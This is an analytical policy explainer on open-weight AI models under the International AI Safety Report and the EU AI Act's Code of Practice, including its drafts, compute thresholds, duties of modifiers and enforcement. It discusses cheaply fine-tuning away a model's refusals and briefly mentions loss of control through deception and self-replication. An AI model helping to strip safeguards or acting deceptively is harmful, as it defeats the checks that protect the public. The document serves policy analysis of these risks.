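Bengio and colleagues write that filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning "10 times more effectively" than defences that developers add after training. They don't explain what was ten times greater, such as the amount of fine-tuning a model withstood or the cost of the attack. They also warn that filtering may reduce useful abilities, which is a drawback for a model intended for medicine or biology.

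The figure probably comes from a paper by O'Brien and colleagues, which presents filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Stephen Casper, one of the paper's two lead authors, also belongs to the report's writing group, and several of his co-authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which helps run the report. These ties don't make the result wrong, but a test by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence for it than its inclusion in the report.

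### Gaps in the evidence

The International AI Safety Report names the real-world effectiveness of technical defences as a key gap in the evidence. Researchers have proposed data filtering, tamper-resistant training and defences against jailbreaks, but it remains hard to test how robust these are, and their value against real attackers is uncertain. In a separate section on safeguards, the report goes further and refers to "fundamental limitations" on how thoroughly anyone can safeguard and monitor open-weight models. In November, Bengio and colleagues had called the techniques immature, which suggests that they might improve with time, whereas "fundamental limitations" suggests that some of the problem will remain however good they become.

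The International AI Safety Report also states that major developers are adopting these defences, citing gpt-oss as an example. But when OpenAI tested maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, it measured their capabilities, not whether they still refused harmful requests.

Casper and colleagues' findings on adoption are less encouraging. They checked the documentation of open-weight models for five categories of safeguards and found that developers generally didn't report on tamper resistance, tampering evaluations or ways of tracing a model's origin. Some developers may have done such work without publishing it, but then outsiders can't judge how well it went and other developers can't learn from it.

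### Closed weights can leak

The comparison between open and closed models assumes that companies can keep the weights of closed models secret. Anyone who stole the weights of a leading closed model could remove its safeguards, just as they could with an open one. The stolen model would probably be more capable than open models, and its developer would have had no chance to prepare it for open release, for example by filtering the training data more strictly.

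As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. They cite research indicating that data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Companies could make some security improvements fairly quickly, but securing hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take years. A government that restricted open weights would therefore also need to consider how well companies protect closed weights.

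### The choices left to policymakers

The 2026 edition mentions two opposite ways of treating open-weight models in law. Governments could impose special requirements on some of them, such as stricter testing before release, because their safeguards can be removed and their release can't be undone. Governments could also give some of them special exemptions, for instance from reporting duties, because of the benefits of openness. Bengio and colleagues don't choose between the two approaches.

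The International AI Safety Report also expresses more doubt than before about the marginal-risk test. In January 2025 it described broad expert agreement on the test. It now keeps the test as "one approach" and describes it as complex in practice, because a model's effect on risk after release depends heavily on context. It also raises the concern, familiar from criticism of the NTIA's test, that small increases in risk can add up over many releases.

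Governments making these choices face what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may adopt rules that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks. The report doesn't say which is worse. The NTIA faced the same problem and chose to wait and monitor. With open weights, though, waiting too long is harder to correct than adopting a bad rule. A government can repeal the rule, but it can't recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded the weights.

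The International AI Safety Report also describes it as unclear who should be held accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Suppose a company publishes a model, a stranger removes its safeguards and shares the result, and another person uses that copy to commit a crime. The criminal is plainly responsible but may be hard to find. The stranger may be anonymous or live in another country. The company is easy to find, but it trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

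## How did removable safeguards enter the EU AI Act and the drafting of its Code of Practice?

An explanatory passage in the EU AI Act lists "the potential to remove guardrails" (safeguards) among the factors that influence the risks of the most capable models. By their third draft, in March 2025, the independent experts drafting the Code of Practice wanted companies to include the removal of safeguards in their risk analysis and, where necessary, to let testers use models without them. They had also dropped several duties that a company could hardly carry out once its model's weights were public.

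### Which models carry systemic risk

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Some of its rules apply to every general-purpose AI model, and stricter rules apply to those with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes the relevant articles.

Under Article 3, a systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the model's reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

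Under Article 51, a model belongs to the stricter category if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs) to train it. A FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is:

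C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of FLOPs, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. The rule assumes that the model uses all its weights for every token, which some large models don't. A model with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, over the threshold. A model with 100 billion weights and the same data would need 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, just below the threshold.

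The presumption applies in the same way to open and closed models. It roughly tracks how capable a model is, but not how easily people can alter it. By the same rule of thumb, fine-tuning the larger model on a million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, roughly a ten-millionth of the threshold. Someone could therefore remove a model's refusals without noticeably changing its total training compute.

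The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that some less advanced models may also pose systemic risks, for example because of their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools or carry out longer tasks). The examples do not include removable safeguards. Providers must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the systemic-risk threshold or learning that a model will meet it, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

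### The exemption for open-source models

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build products on the models. Article 53(2) exempts providers whose models have a free and open-source licence that meets certain conditions. A developer that publishes its model's weights could still fail to qualify if the licence restricts what people may do with the model. Exempt providers still need a policy for complying with copyright law.

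The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The EU therefore treats weaker open-source models more leniently than closed ones, but gives the most capable models the same duties whether they are open or closed.

Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk have to:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources
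- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

A company that plans to publish a model's weights can test the model beforehand as thoroughly as any other company, but the other duties are harder for it to fulfil. It may never hear about incidents involving other people's copies, and protecting the weights from theft makes little sense once they are public.

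### Recital 110

Recital 110 of the AI Act lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the influences on systemic risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, these risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and they also depend on factors such as conditions of misuse, the model's access to tools and "release and distribution strategies". Recitals explain the reasons for an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they don't impose duties by themselves.

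Legislators did not explain how much weight to give removable guardrails or how to measure them. Biden's executive order had gone further in one respect, because its definition covered models that people could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks. In the EU, the category depends mainly on capabilities, and removable guardrails only affect how serious the risk is.

This approach leaves out some of the harm that altered open-weight models already cause. For instance, the small image generators that people use to make sexual images of children are far from the most advanced general-purpose models. In the Code's second draft, the drafters asked companies to consider these images when looking for additional systemic risks. Under the third draft, companies had to select such a risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

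### Who drafted the Code

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. They led four working groups:

- transparency and copyright, chaired by Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert
- risk assessment, chaired by Matthias Samwald
- technical risk mitigation, chaired by Yoshua Bengio
- governance, chaired by Marietje Schaake

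The last three groups wrote the rules for models with systemic risk. Bengio was also leading the International AI Safety Report, and the drafters took their definition of "open-weight" from its January 2025 edition. Rishi Bommasani, who had co-led the paper on marginal risk that the NTIA used, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright. The three reviews therefore share some of their experts.

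Hundreds of people from industry, academia and civil society took part in drafting the Code. An initial consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336. The chairs also met representatives of EU governments and the European Parliament, and held workshops for model providers. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions one of these workshops, held on 23 October 2024.

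### The first draft, November 2024

The Commission announced the Code's first draft on 14 November 2024 in *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Participants had two weeks to comment. The Code would reflect "notable exemptions for providers of open-source models", according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

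The drafters sorted systemic risks by type, nature and source, as DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* describes. They covered both safety (preventing the model from doing harm) and security (preventing people from stealing it) in a single measure, Measure 12.

In the second draft, the drafters separated the two and limited the security commitment to unreleased weights. A company would have to protect its weights from theft until it securely deleted or published them. This settled how an open-weight developer could meet the cybersecurity duty, but it did not protect the model's safeguards after publication.

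Some respondents to the first draft wanted to know exactly which safety measures the Code would require. The drafters answered that there were "few established solutions that are known to work". They instead listed measures for companies to consider, including filtering the training data, filtering user inputs and model outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users. The third draft required companies to implement such measures where necessary to make the risk acceptable.

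The list suits closed models better, because only filtering the training data still offers much protection once people can alter the weights. Yet the drafters did not single out filtering for open-weight models or add tamper resistance to the list.

### Guardrail removal as a source of risk

In December 2024, the drafters repeated the recital almost word for word in the second draft, listing "Potential to remove guardrails" as a source of systemic risk alongside release strategies and the theft of model weights. In one place, signatories committed to considering these sources in their risk analysis, but under the measure on risk analysis itself, they "may consider" them.

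In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), the phrase had become "Vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails". The drafters explained only that they had refined the list, but the new wording changes the meaning in two ways. Vulnerability is a matter of degree, so a company could argue that its model's safeguards are harder to remove than another's, which gives developers some reason to work on tamper resistance. "Adversarial" suggests a deliberate attack and seems to exclude users who weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it on harmless data, whereas the recital's wording covers both cases.

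The drafters also required companies to use the list. For each systemic risk a company selected, it would have to describe at least one scenario in which the model could cause the harm. It would have to base its account of the sources of risk on the list "at least", and consider foreseeable misuse, "whether negligent, reckless, or wilful". Researchers had been cheaply removing refusals from models since 2023, so a developer of open-weight models could hardly claim this was unforeseeable.

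In a related change, the drafters added to the description of loss of control that it could result from "intentional modifications, or attempts to bypass safeguards". Loss of control was one of four risks that every signatory would have to assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### Testing models without their safeguards

The drafters required testers to use good "elicitation", which means trying to bring out everything a model can do. In the second draft, they suggested methods including fine-tuning the model, disabling its safeguards, and testing versions that developers had trained to be helpful but not to refuse.

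Companies would also have had to report each model's risk both with and without safety and security measures. The estimate with measures is usually more realistic for a closed model, provided the measures work. For an open-weight model, the estimate without them may be closer to the risk the public will face, because somebody is likely to remove the refusals and share the modified model.

In the third draft, the drafters asked testers to find the "upper limit" of a model's current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities and propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways). They moved the list of methods, including testing without safeguards, into a note for a possible future recital. But elsewhere they added a firmer provision that would require companies to give testers, where necessary, the ability to fine-tune the model and access to a version without safeguards. The drafters suggested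 that giving testers at least 20 business days could show that they had enough time for most risks.

This came closer to a tampering evaluation than anything the NTIA had recommended. It also applied to closed models. Testers of a closed model need to know what it could do if its safeguards failed or someone stole the weights.

Companies would have to match, in their tests, the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. In March the drafters added a qualification that could weaken the tests: some of these people might not be able to bring out everything the model can do. That is reasonable for a closed model, where each attacker has to get past the safeguards personally. But with open weights, unskilled people can use a model that someone else has altered, so a company that tested only what they could do alone would underestimate the risk.

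The testing measures also don't specify how to measure a model's vulnerability to the removal of guardrails, which the drafters listed as a source of risk. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model can do once they are gone, but not how hard they are to remove.

### Duties that continue after release

The largest concessions to open-weight developers concerned what happens after publication. The drafters changed these duties between December 2024 and March 2025:

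| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests by businesses that use the model | A company that doesn't build products on its own model must enforce licence terms requiring users to test it | The company must make "best efforts" to obtain the information it needs |
| Evidence from users | If other monitoring falls short, licences must require users to share key evidence of systemic risks | The company must make "best efforts" to cooperate with users, with no required licence terms |
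| Monitoring after a model's retirement | Providers of open-source models must continue it | No requirement |
| Repeat assessments | At least every six months | When particular events make them necessary |

The licence terms would have caused particular problems for open-weight developers. A licence that requires every user to test a model and report back might no longer count as free and open-source. The second draft also set a target for half of licensees to report useful evidence about the highest risks, but a developer may not know how many people have downloaded its model or who they are.

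The drafters said they wanted companies to have flexibility in how they collect information. They removed the duty to monitor retired models because they thought companies would struggle to carry it out, particularly once the weights were public, and could spend the effort better elsewhere. This is understandable, but it leaves a gap because copies of a retired open-weight model still work, including any that have had their refusals removed.

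Companies would still have to monitor models while offering them, and they could choose methods that don't depend on seeing users' conversations. The third draft suggests looking for the model in software repositories and known malware, watching public forums for new kinds of use, and paying people to report faults. An open-weight developer could use all of these methods but would miss altered models that people keep private.

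The drafters usually attributed objections to "stakeholders" or "some respondents", so their notes don't show who argued for each change. In both drafts, they acknowledged that commitments might need to reflect "the different tools providers have available" when weights are public.

Some changes removed advantages for open-weight developers. In December, the drafters set numerical targets for many commitments, with lower targets for some open-source providers. For example, companies were to spend 10 per cent of their research staff's hours on exploratory safety research, but the target was zero for those that released only open-source models. By March, the drafters had dropped the numerical targets, often because companies could meet them without achieving their purpose. They had also removed the special allowance for open-source providers.

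### Staged release and withdrawal

Both drafts suggested that companies could start with "a closed release before any open release". The December draft only required companies to explain whether and how they would release a model in stages. The March draft required them to make their best efforts to do so where necessary. A closed period can reveal some misuse before the open release, but it doesn't show what people can do once they can change the weights.

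The drafters also had to decide what a company should do if a model proved too dangerous after release. In December, they asked for a plan to take models out of use, but only "where not openly released". In March, they removed this exception. A company would have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or "otherwise address the systemic risks". Withdrawing an open-weight model would do little more than end downloads.

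This makes the decision to publish especially important. The drafters required companies to allow a safety margin for possible improvements to a model after release. The company makes most of those improvements itself when the model is closed, but the margin for an open-weight model should presumably also cover abilities that other people add through fine-tuning.

### Models based on other models

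In the third draft, the drafters let companies reuse earlier test results for "safely derived models", such as a smaller or fine-tuned version of a model that had already met the Code's safety requirements. They warned that a broad definition could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback.

A company could not use this shortcut for changes that would foreseeably "remove or weaken safety and security mitigations". It would have to reassess a version without refusals, even if that version scored no higher on general benchmarks. It also could not use the shortcut for changes to risk-related "affordances", which are features of a model or its setting that affect what people can do with it. The drafters listed release strategies among a model's affordances and contextual factors, which suggests that a company could not simply reuse a closed model's tests to justify publishing the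 weights of a version derived from it.

The rule would have bound only companies that signed the Code, so it could not have stopped an anonymous person from removing a model's refusals. The drafters wrote in both drafts that people who modify models should have legal duties only for their own changes. They expected the AI Office to explain when such people would have any duties at all.

### Should developers have to prove that open release is safe?

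The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wants stricter conditions for publishing weights. In *Beyond the binary*, it argues that developers should publish the weights of advanced models only if there is credible evidence that the developers can effectively reduce the risks. The paper discusses events up to July 2025, so it came after the third draft. The Centre wants safety institutes to set risk thresholds and testing methods, and suggests that the AI Office's evaluators develop methods specifically for open-weight models. It warns that closed models could otherwise face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones receive very little.

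The Centre says that DeepSeek's open-weight R1, after an update in May 2025, scored higher on combined benchmarks than Opus 4, a closed model that Anthropic had flagged as a potentially high risk for weapons. It admits that these benchmarks don't match Anthropic's own tests, so the comparison doesn't show that R1 was as dangerous. Its stronger point is that the two companies followed no common standard, so one could publish a model that the other would have considered too dangerous to release.

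The third draft partly meets this demand. Before releasing any model with systemic risk, open or closed, a company would have to conclude that the risk was acceptable and explain its reasoning to the AI Office. The NTIA, by contrast, had wanted significant evidence before the government restricted publication.

However, each company would set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could still reach opposite decisions about similar models, although the AI Office would see their reasons. Each company would also have to state whether outsiders, including governments, had influenced its decisions, but it would not need their permission.

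### From the third draft to the final Code

The AI Act set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for the final Code, but the Commission did not publish it until July. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a separate Safety and Security chapter that providers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the Act's rules on systemic risk. The drafters had cautioned in the second and third drafts that following the Code would not be conclusive evidence of compliance.

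## What does the final EU Code require of a company that releases open weights?

Under the final Code of Practice, a company may publish the weights of a model with systemic risk only after concluding that the risk is acceptable. It must consider that people may remove the model's safeguards, and make those safeguards robust enough against fine-tuning attacks. But the Code does not ban open weights or set a minimum level of tamper resistance. Each company sets its own criteria, and the AI Office can read its reasoning but does not approve releases in advance. Someone who later removes the model's refusals will almost never have duties under the same rules.

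*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out ten commitments on safety and security for providers of the most advanced models. Suppose a company that has signed the Code trains a language model with 70 billion weights on 24 trillion tokens and plans to upload the weights to a public website. By the rule of thumb for training compute, this training takes 6 × 70 billion × 24 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ FLOPs, just enough for regulators to presume that the model has systemic risk.

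The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published eight days after the Code, explain who counts as a provider. They treat the first upload to a public repository as placing the model on the EU market, and regard the developer, rather than the website hosting the model, as the provider. Having safeguards doesn't exempt a model from the systemic-risk category. Like the White House in 2023, the Commission classifies a model by what it can do rather than by what its developer has trained it to refuse.

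The company must first write a safety framework explaining how it will assess and control risks. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release.

### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess the same four risks as in the third draft, including weapons and loss of control. It must also look for other risks, and the examples to consider include sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented.

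The final EU Code lists factors that can give rise to systemic risks, including "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", which was already in the third draft, and "release and distribution strategies". It also lists characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk, such as harm that is hard to reverse and harm that a small number of people can cause. These two characteristics describe the main worry about open weights fairly well.

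The final text is weaker on loss of control than the third draft. It no longer mentions intentional modification or attempts to bypass safeguards, and covers only causes within the model, such as deception and self-replication.

However, the Code defines "model" broadly. When a company assesses risk, the word generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including advanced versions with "limited or no" safeguards. The company therefore has to consider its model both as trained and with its refusals removed.

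The company then writes scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm, but it decides how many to write and in how much detail. This choice affects every later step. Removing safeguards hardly matters if the company imagines only an unskilled person typing prompts, but it matters a great deal if one skilled person alters the model and thousands of others download the result.

### Testing the model as a misuser would

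The company's testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's capabilities as the attackers in its scenarios. The Code says testing must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors", and it mentions fine-tuning as one technique. Because anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, a company that tested only with prompts would not meet this standard in any scenario involving a skilled attacker.

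The final version drops the third draft's qualification about less able misusers, and "at least" makes the misuser's skill a minimum for the tests.

However, Samwald and colleagues don't say how skilled or well funded a misuser who removes refusals from a published model might be. They are much more precise about people who might steal a model's weights. Companies have to protect unreleased weights against, among others, outside groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the theft. A company could reasonably assume the same skill and budget for the misuser, since a group that would spend €1 million to steal weights could spend it on altering free ones.

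As in the third draft, the company must give testers enough time and, where appropriate, access to a version with few or no safeguards. It must also give them enough engineering support to fix refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe.

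A separate provision requires the company to test whether its safeguards withstand attacks, and again gives fine-tuning as an example. How thorough these tests are depends on how much the company's safety case relies on the safeguards. If the company argues that the model is harmless even without refusals, it has little need to measure how well the refusals withstand attacks.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

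For each of the four main risks, the company has to define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain how it will use them to judge whether a risk is acceptable. It also has to leave a safety margin in case safeguards fail or someone deactivates them, tests missed some abilities, or the model improves after the assessment.

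Suppose the company sets a tier for biological risk at the point where a model could help someone with an ordinary biology degree make a dangerous pathogen. It then tests a version of its model without refusals. If that version stays well below the tier, the company can justify publishing the weights even if anyone can remove the refusals for a few hundred dollars, because the model would still be below the tier without them.

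If the version without refusals reaches the tier, the company has to rely on safeguards. The provider of a closed model could cite filters, monitoring and its power to close accounts. A company that has released its weights can rely only on protection built into them, which enough fine-tuning can undo, so it would have difficulty explaining why the risk is acceptable.

Applied strictly, the Code should stop signatories from publishing a model that would be too dangerous without its refusals. Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as not releasing the model, restricting its availability, or withdrawing or recalling it. For open weights, only not releasing the model reliably works.

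But Samwald and colleagues don't say where the tiers should be. A company could set them high or interpret its tests generously. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* criticises how much discretion providers have in evaluating and documenting biological risks. Providers use different methods and baselines, which makes their results hard to compare.

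The Code also recognises the precautionary principle, particularly where the science doesn't yet allow a complete assessment. A signatory has to justify its release even when the evidence is incomplete.

### Safeguards that withstand fine-tuning

Measure 5.1 comes closest to requiring tamper resistance. A company's safety measures must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", and the company must choose them with its "release and distribution strategy" in mind. Refusals that are adequate on a monitored service may therefore not be enough in a model that people can download.

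The measure doesn't specify how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard must withstand, or how much an attack should cost. The meaning of "sufficiently" depends on the company's own judgement about acceptable risk. A company whose model is harmless without refusals could publish it with refusals that are easy to remove. For a more dangerous model, even the best available defence might not be enough.

Most of the safety measures that Samwald and colleagues give as examples suit closed models better, as in the drafts. Filtering training data still protects open weights, but their example is removing data that might teach a model to misrepresent its reasoning, and they don't mention knowledge about weapons. A company can also offer businesses tools for using the model safely, or offer the model only through an API at first, before deciding whether to publish the weights.

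Limiting access at first is probably the most useful of these for the company, provided it reassesses the model before publishing the weights. The Code calls for a new assessment when a model's "affordances" change materially, and moving from an API to a public download would presumably count. The company would then have to consider fine-tuning attacks that API users could not carry out.

### Models already released

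The company might argue that its model adds little risk because people can already download a similar one. The Code allows such comparisons in two places, but neither provision permits the release on that basis alone.

A signatory can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have reached the market before the Code came out or have completed the full assessment. The signatory must also have enough information about the reference model and no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. If another developer made the reference model, the signatory needs all the information required for a full assessment, not just the weights.

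The new model must then score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. It must also create no new kind of risk scenario and have no known difference, including in safeguards or affordances, that would materially increase the risk. An open-weight model that resembles a closed one would probably fail this test, because the public could remove its refusals. A company whose model passes can skip the outside evaluations and some reporting, but it must still decide whether the risk is acceptable.

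The other comparison affects only security. The Code doesn't require a company to protect a model's weights if the model's capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights are already public. The exemption makes some sense because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. Each capable open release can therefore reduce the number of closed models that signatories have to protect.

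The Code doesn't explain how to compare models with different strengths. For example, it is unclear whether a provider could stop protecting a closed model that is weaker than an open one overall but better at biology.

As in the second draft, the company has to protect its model only "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". This protection stops anyone else from releasing the model before the tests have finished.

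The AI Office told signatories at a meeting on 17 July 2026 that companies may use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and must meet strict requirements for evidence and procedure, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Such clauses presumably let a company accept a risk because similar models already pose it. The NTIA had required the same comparison before counting any risk.

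### Reporting to the AI Office

Before release, the company has to write a Model Report that justifies releasing the model and explains its safety margin. The report describes each safeguard and its limitations. It also compares the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities.

The company also has to state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. One might be that someone finds an easy way to restore knowledge the company had filtered out. The company could not then protect copies of the open weights that others already had, so it should consider before release how likely such a discovery is.

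The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, so it could receive the report on the day the weights appear. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must explain why the company considers the risk acceptable, but need not include the test results.

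This delay does limited harm with a closed model, because the provider can still act on the AI Office's concerns. With an open-weight model, people could have three weeks to copy and alter the weights before officials see the full evidence. The drafters could easily have written a stricter rule for open releases, but they gave both kinds the same deadline.

### After release

The company must keep gathering information about the model for as long as it offers the model. It can use the methods suggested in the third draft, such as watching public forums, or trace outputs with watermarks. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights provides access to the released version. If the company also has an internal version trained without refusals, it can let evaluators use that version on controlled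 hardware without publishing it.

At the July 2026 meeting, the AI Office said companies could use data on how people use a model in this monitoring. An open-weight developer may have such data from its own service, but not from copies on other people's machines, where people are most likely to run a model without refusals.

The company must update its Model Report if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. If the model is among its most capable, the company must also provide an update at least every six months unless, for example, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. This is somewhat stricter than the third draft, which had no regular deadline.

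Serious incidents have separate deadlines, which start when the company learns that its model was involved. It has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It also has to investigate the cause, including whether and how people got round the safeguards. But the company may never find out that someone used an altered copy, so the deadlines may never start. Even if the police tell it, it won't have the user's prompts unless the police recover them.

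### The person who removes the safeguards

The Code binds only the companies that sign it. Someone who downloads the model and removes its refusals could still have duties under the AI Act, but only if they count as the provider of the altered model.

The European Commission says that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, they use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOPs. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same one-third test and says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

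For the company's model, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Someone who fine-tunes all 70 billion weights on a million tokens uses about:

6 × 70 billion × 1 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs

This is about one eight-millionth of the threshold. The same calculation for larger amounts of data gives:

| Tokens used in fine-tuning | Approximate FLOPs | Share of the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 4 × 10¹⁷ | one eight-millionth |
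| 1 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | one eight-thousandth |
| 1 trillion | 4 × 10²³ | one-eighth |
| 8 trillion | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | just above the threshold |

Removing refusals may take far fewer than a million tokens. Editing the weights directly can take almost no training, so a compute test is even less suited to detecting this method.

By the Commission's own standard, its compute threshold is a weak indicator, because removing a model's refusals could significantly change its systemic risk while adding almost no compute. The Commission calls the threshold "indicative", so it might have some room to treat someone who removes refusals as a provider even if they fall below it. Its FAQ makes this unlikely in practice, and a company that had relied on the threshold would have grounds to object.

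The Commission chose a high threshold so that organisations would not take on the full duties of a model provider through ordinary customisation. With a lower threshold, a hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own records might have had to write a risk framework for it. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold and says it may change its approach as the technology develops.

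It also explains that a modifier above the threshold should take on the duties for systemic risk because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large change will affect the risk. By the same reasoning, regulators could argue that the company that published the weights remains responsible for considering the risk of someone removing refusals, since that is a small and foreseeable change.

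Responsibility may differ for closed models that customers fine-tune through an API. The Commission says that who controls the weights may be a factor in deciding who modified the model, so the original provider could be responsible for changes its customers request.

### Other laws that may apply

A person who removes a model's refusals may still break other laws, mostly because of what they intend or what happens next. EU countries must make it a crime to distribute a program designed or adapted mainly for attacking computer systems, if the distributor intends others to use it that way. They must also criminalise making and distributing child sexual abuse images, and national laws generally cover people who knowingly help others commit crimes.

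Someone who builds a chatbot or other product on the altered model may become the provider of an AI system. The Commission notes that such providers must follow the AI Act's separate rules for systems, which don't depend on how much training the model received. New EU product liability rules can also treat a business that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. These rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and don't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

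If the licence bans removing safeguards, the company might sue someone who removes them for breach, but it would have to find that person first, and a lawsuit wouldn't remove the altered copies. Such a ban would probably disqualify a less advanced model from the AI Act's open-source exemption, but a company whose model has systemic risk can't use the exemption anyway.

None of these laws clearly covers someone who anonymously posts a general-purpose model without refusals, for free and with no particular crime in mind.

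### Which open-weight developers signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the Code, while xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Several signatories have published weights, including Mistral AI, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and IBM. The list doesn't show whether any of their open-weight models has systemic risk. Many of these models are smaller than the companies' best closed models and may fall below the threshold, in which case the duties described above don't apply to them.

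Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list of signatories. Meta publicly refused to sign on 18 July 2025, according to *AI Act*, an account of the Code by the law firm UGGC Avocats. Meta must still comply with the AI Act. Companies that haven't signed can use other means to show that they comply, but the Commission has said it will check them more closely. GovAI adds that the Code informs how the Commission assesses these alternatives, so a non-signatory may still have to explain how its safeguards would withstand fine-tuning.

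Developers outside the EU have the same duties if they place a model on the EU market. But if a developer first supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its distribution and use in the EU, a business that later builds it into a product sold in the EU may become the provider instead. An open-weight developer could try to use this rule to avoid the duties while people in Europe kept downloading copies of the model from elsewhere.

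### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). Businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider, and staff can report problems anonymously. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

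These powers are most effective before a release. If the Commission learns that a company has not tested for the removal of safeguards, it can press for changes while the weights are still private. After publication, it can fine the company and seek a recall, but neither can retrieve copies that others have already downloaded.

Martino Lena argues that access to companies' documents won't be enough, because the companies still decide what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. For open weights, it could show how much fine-tuning a company tried before calling its safeguards "sufficiently robust".

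The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. The Commission did not publish the recipients' names.

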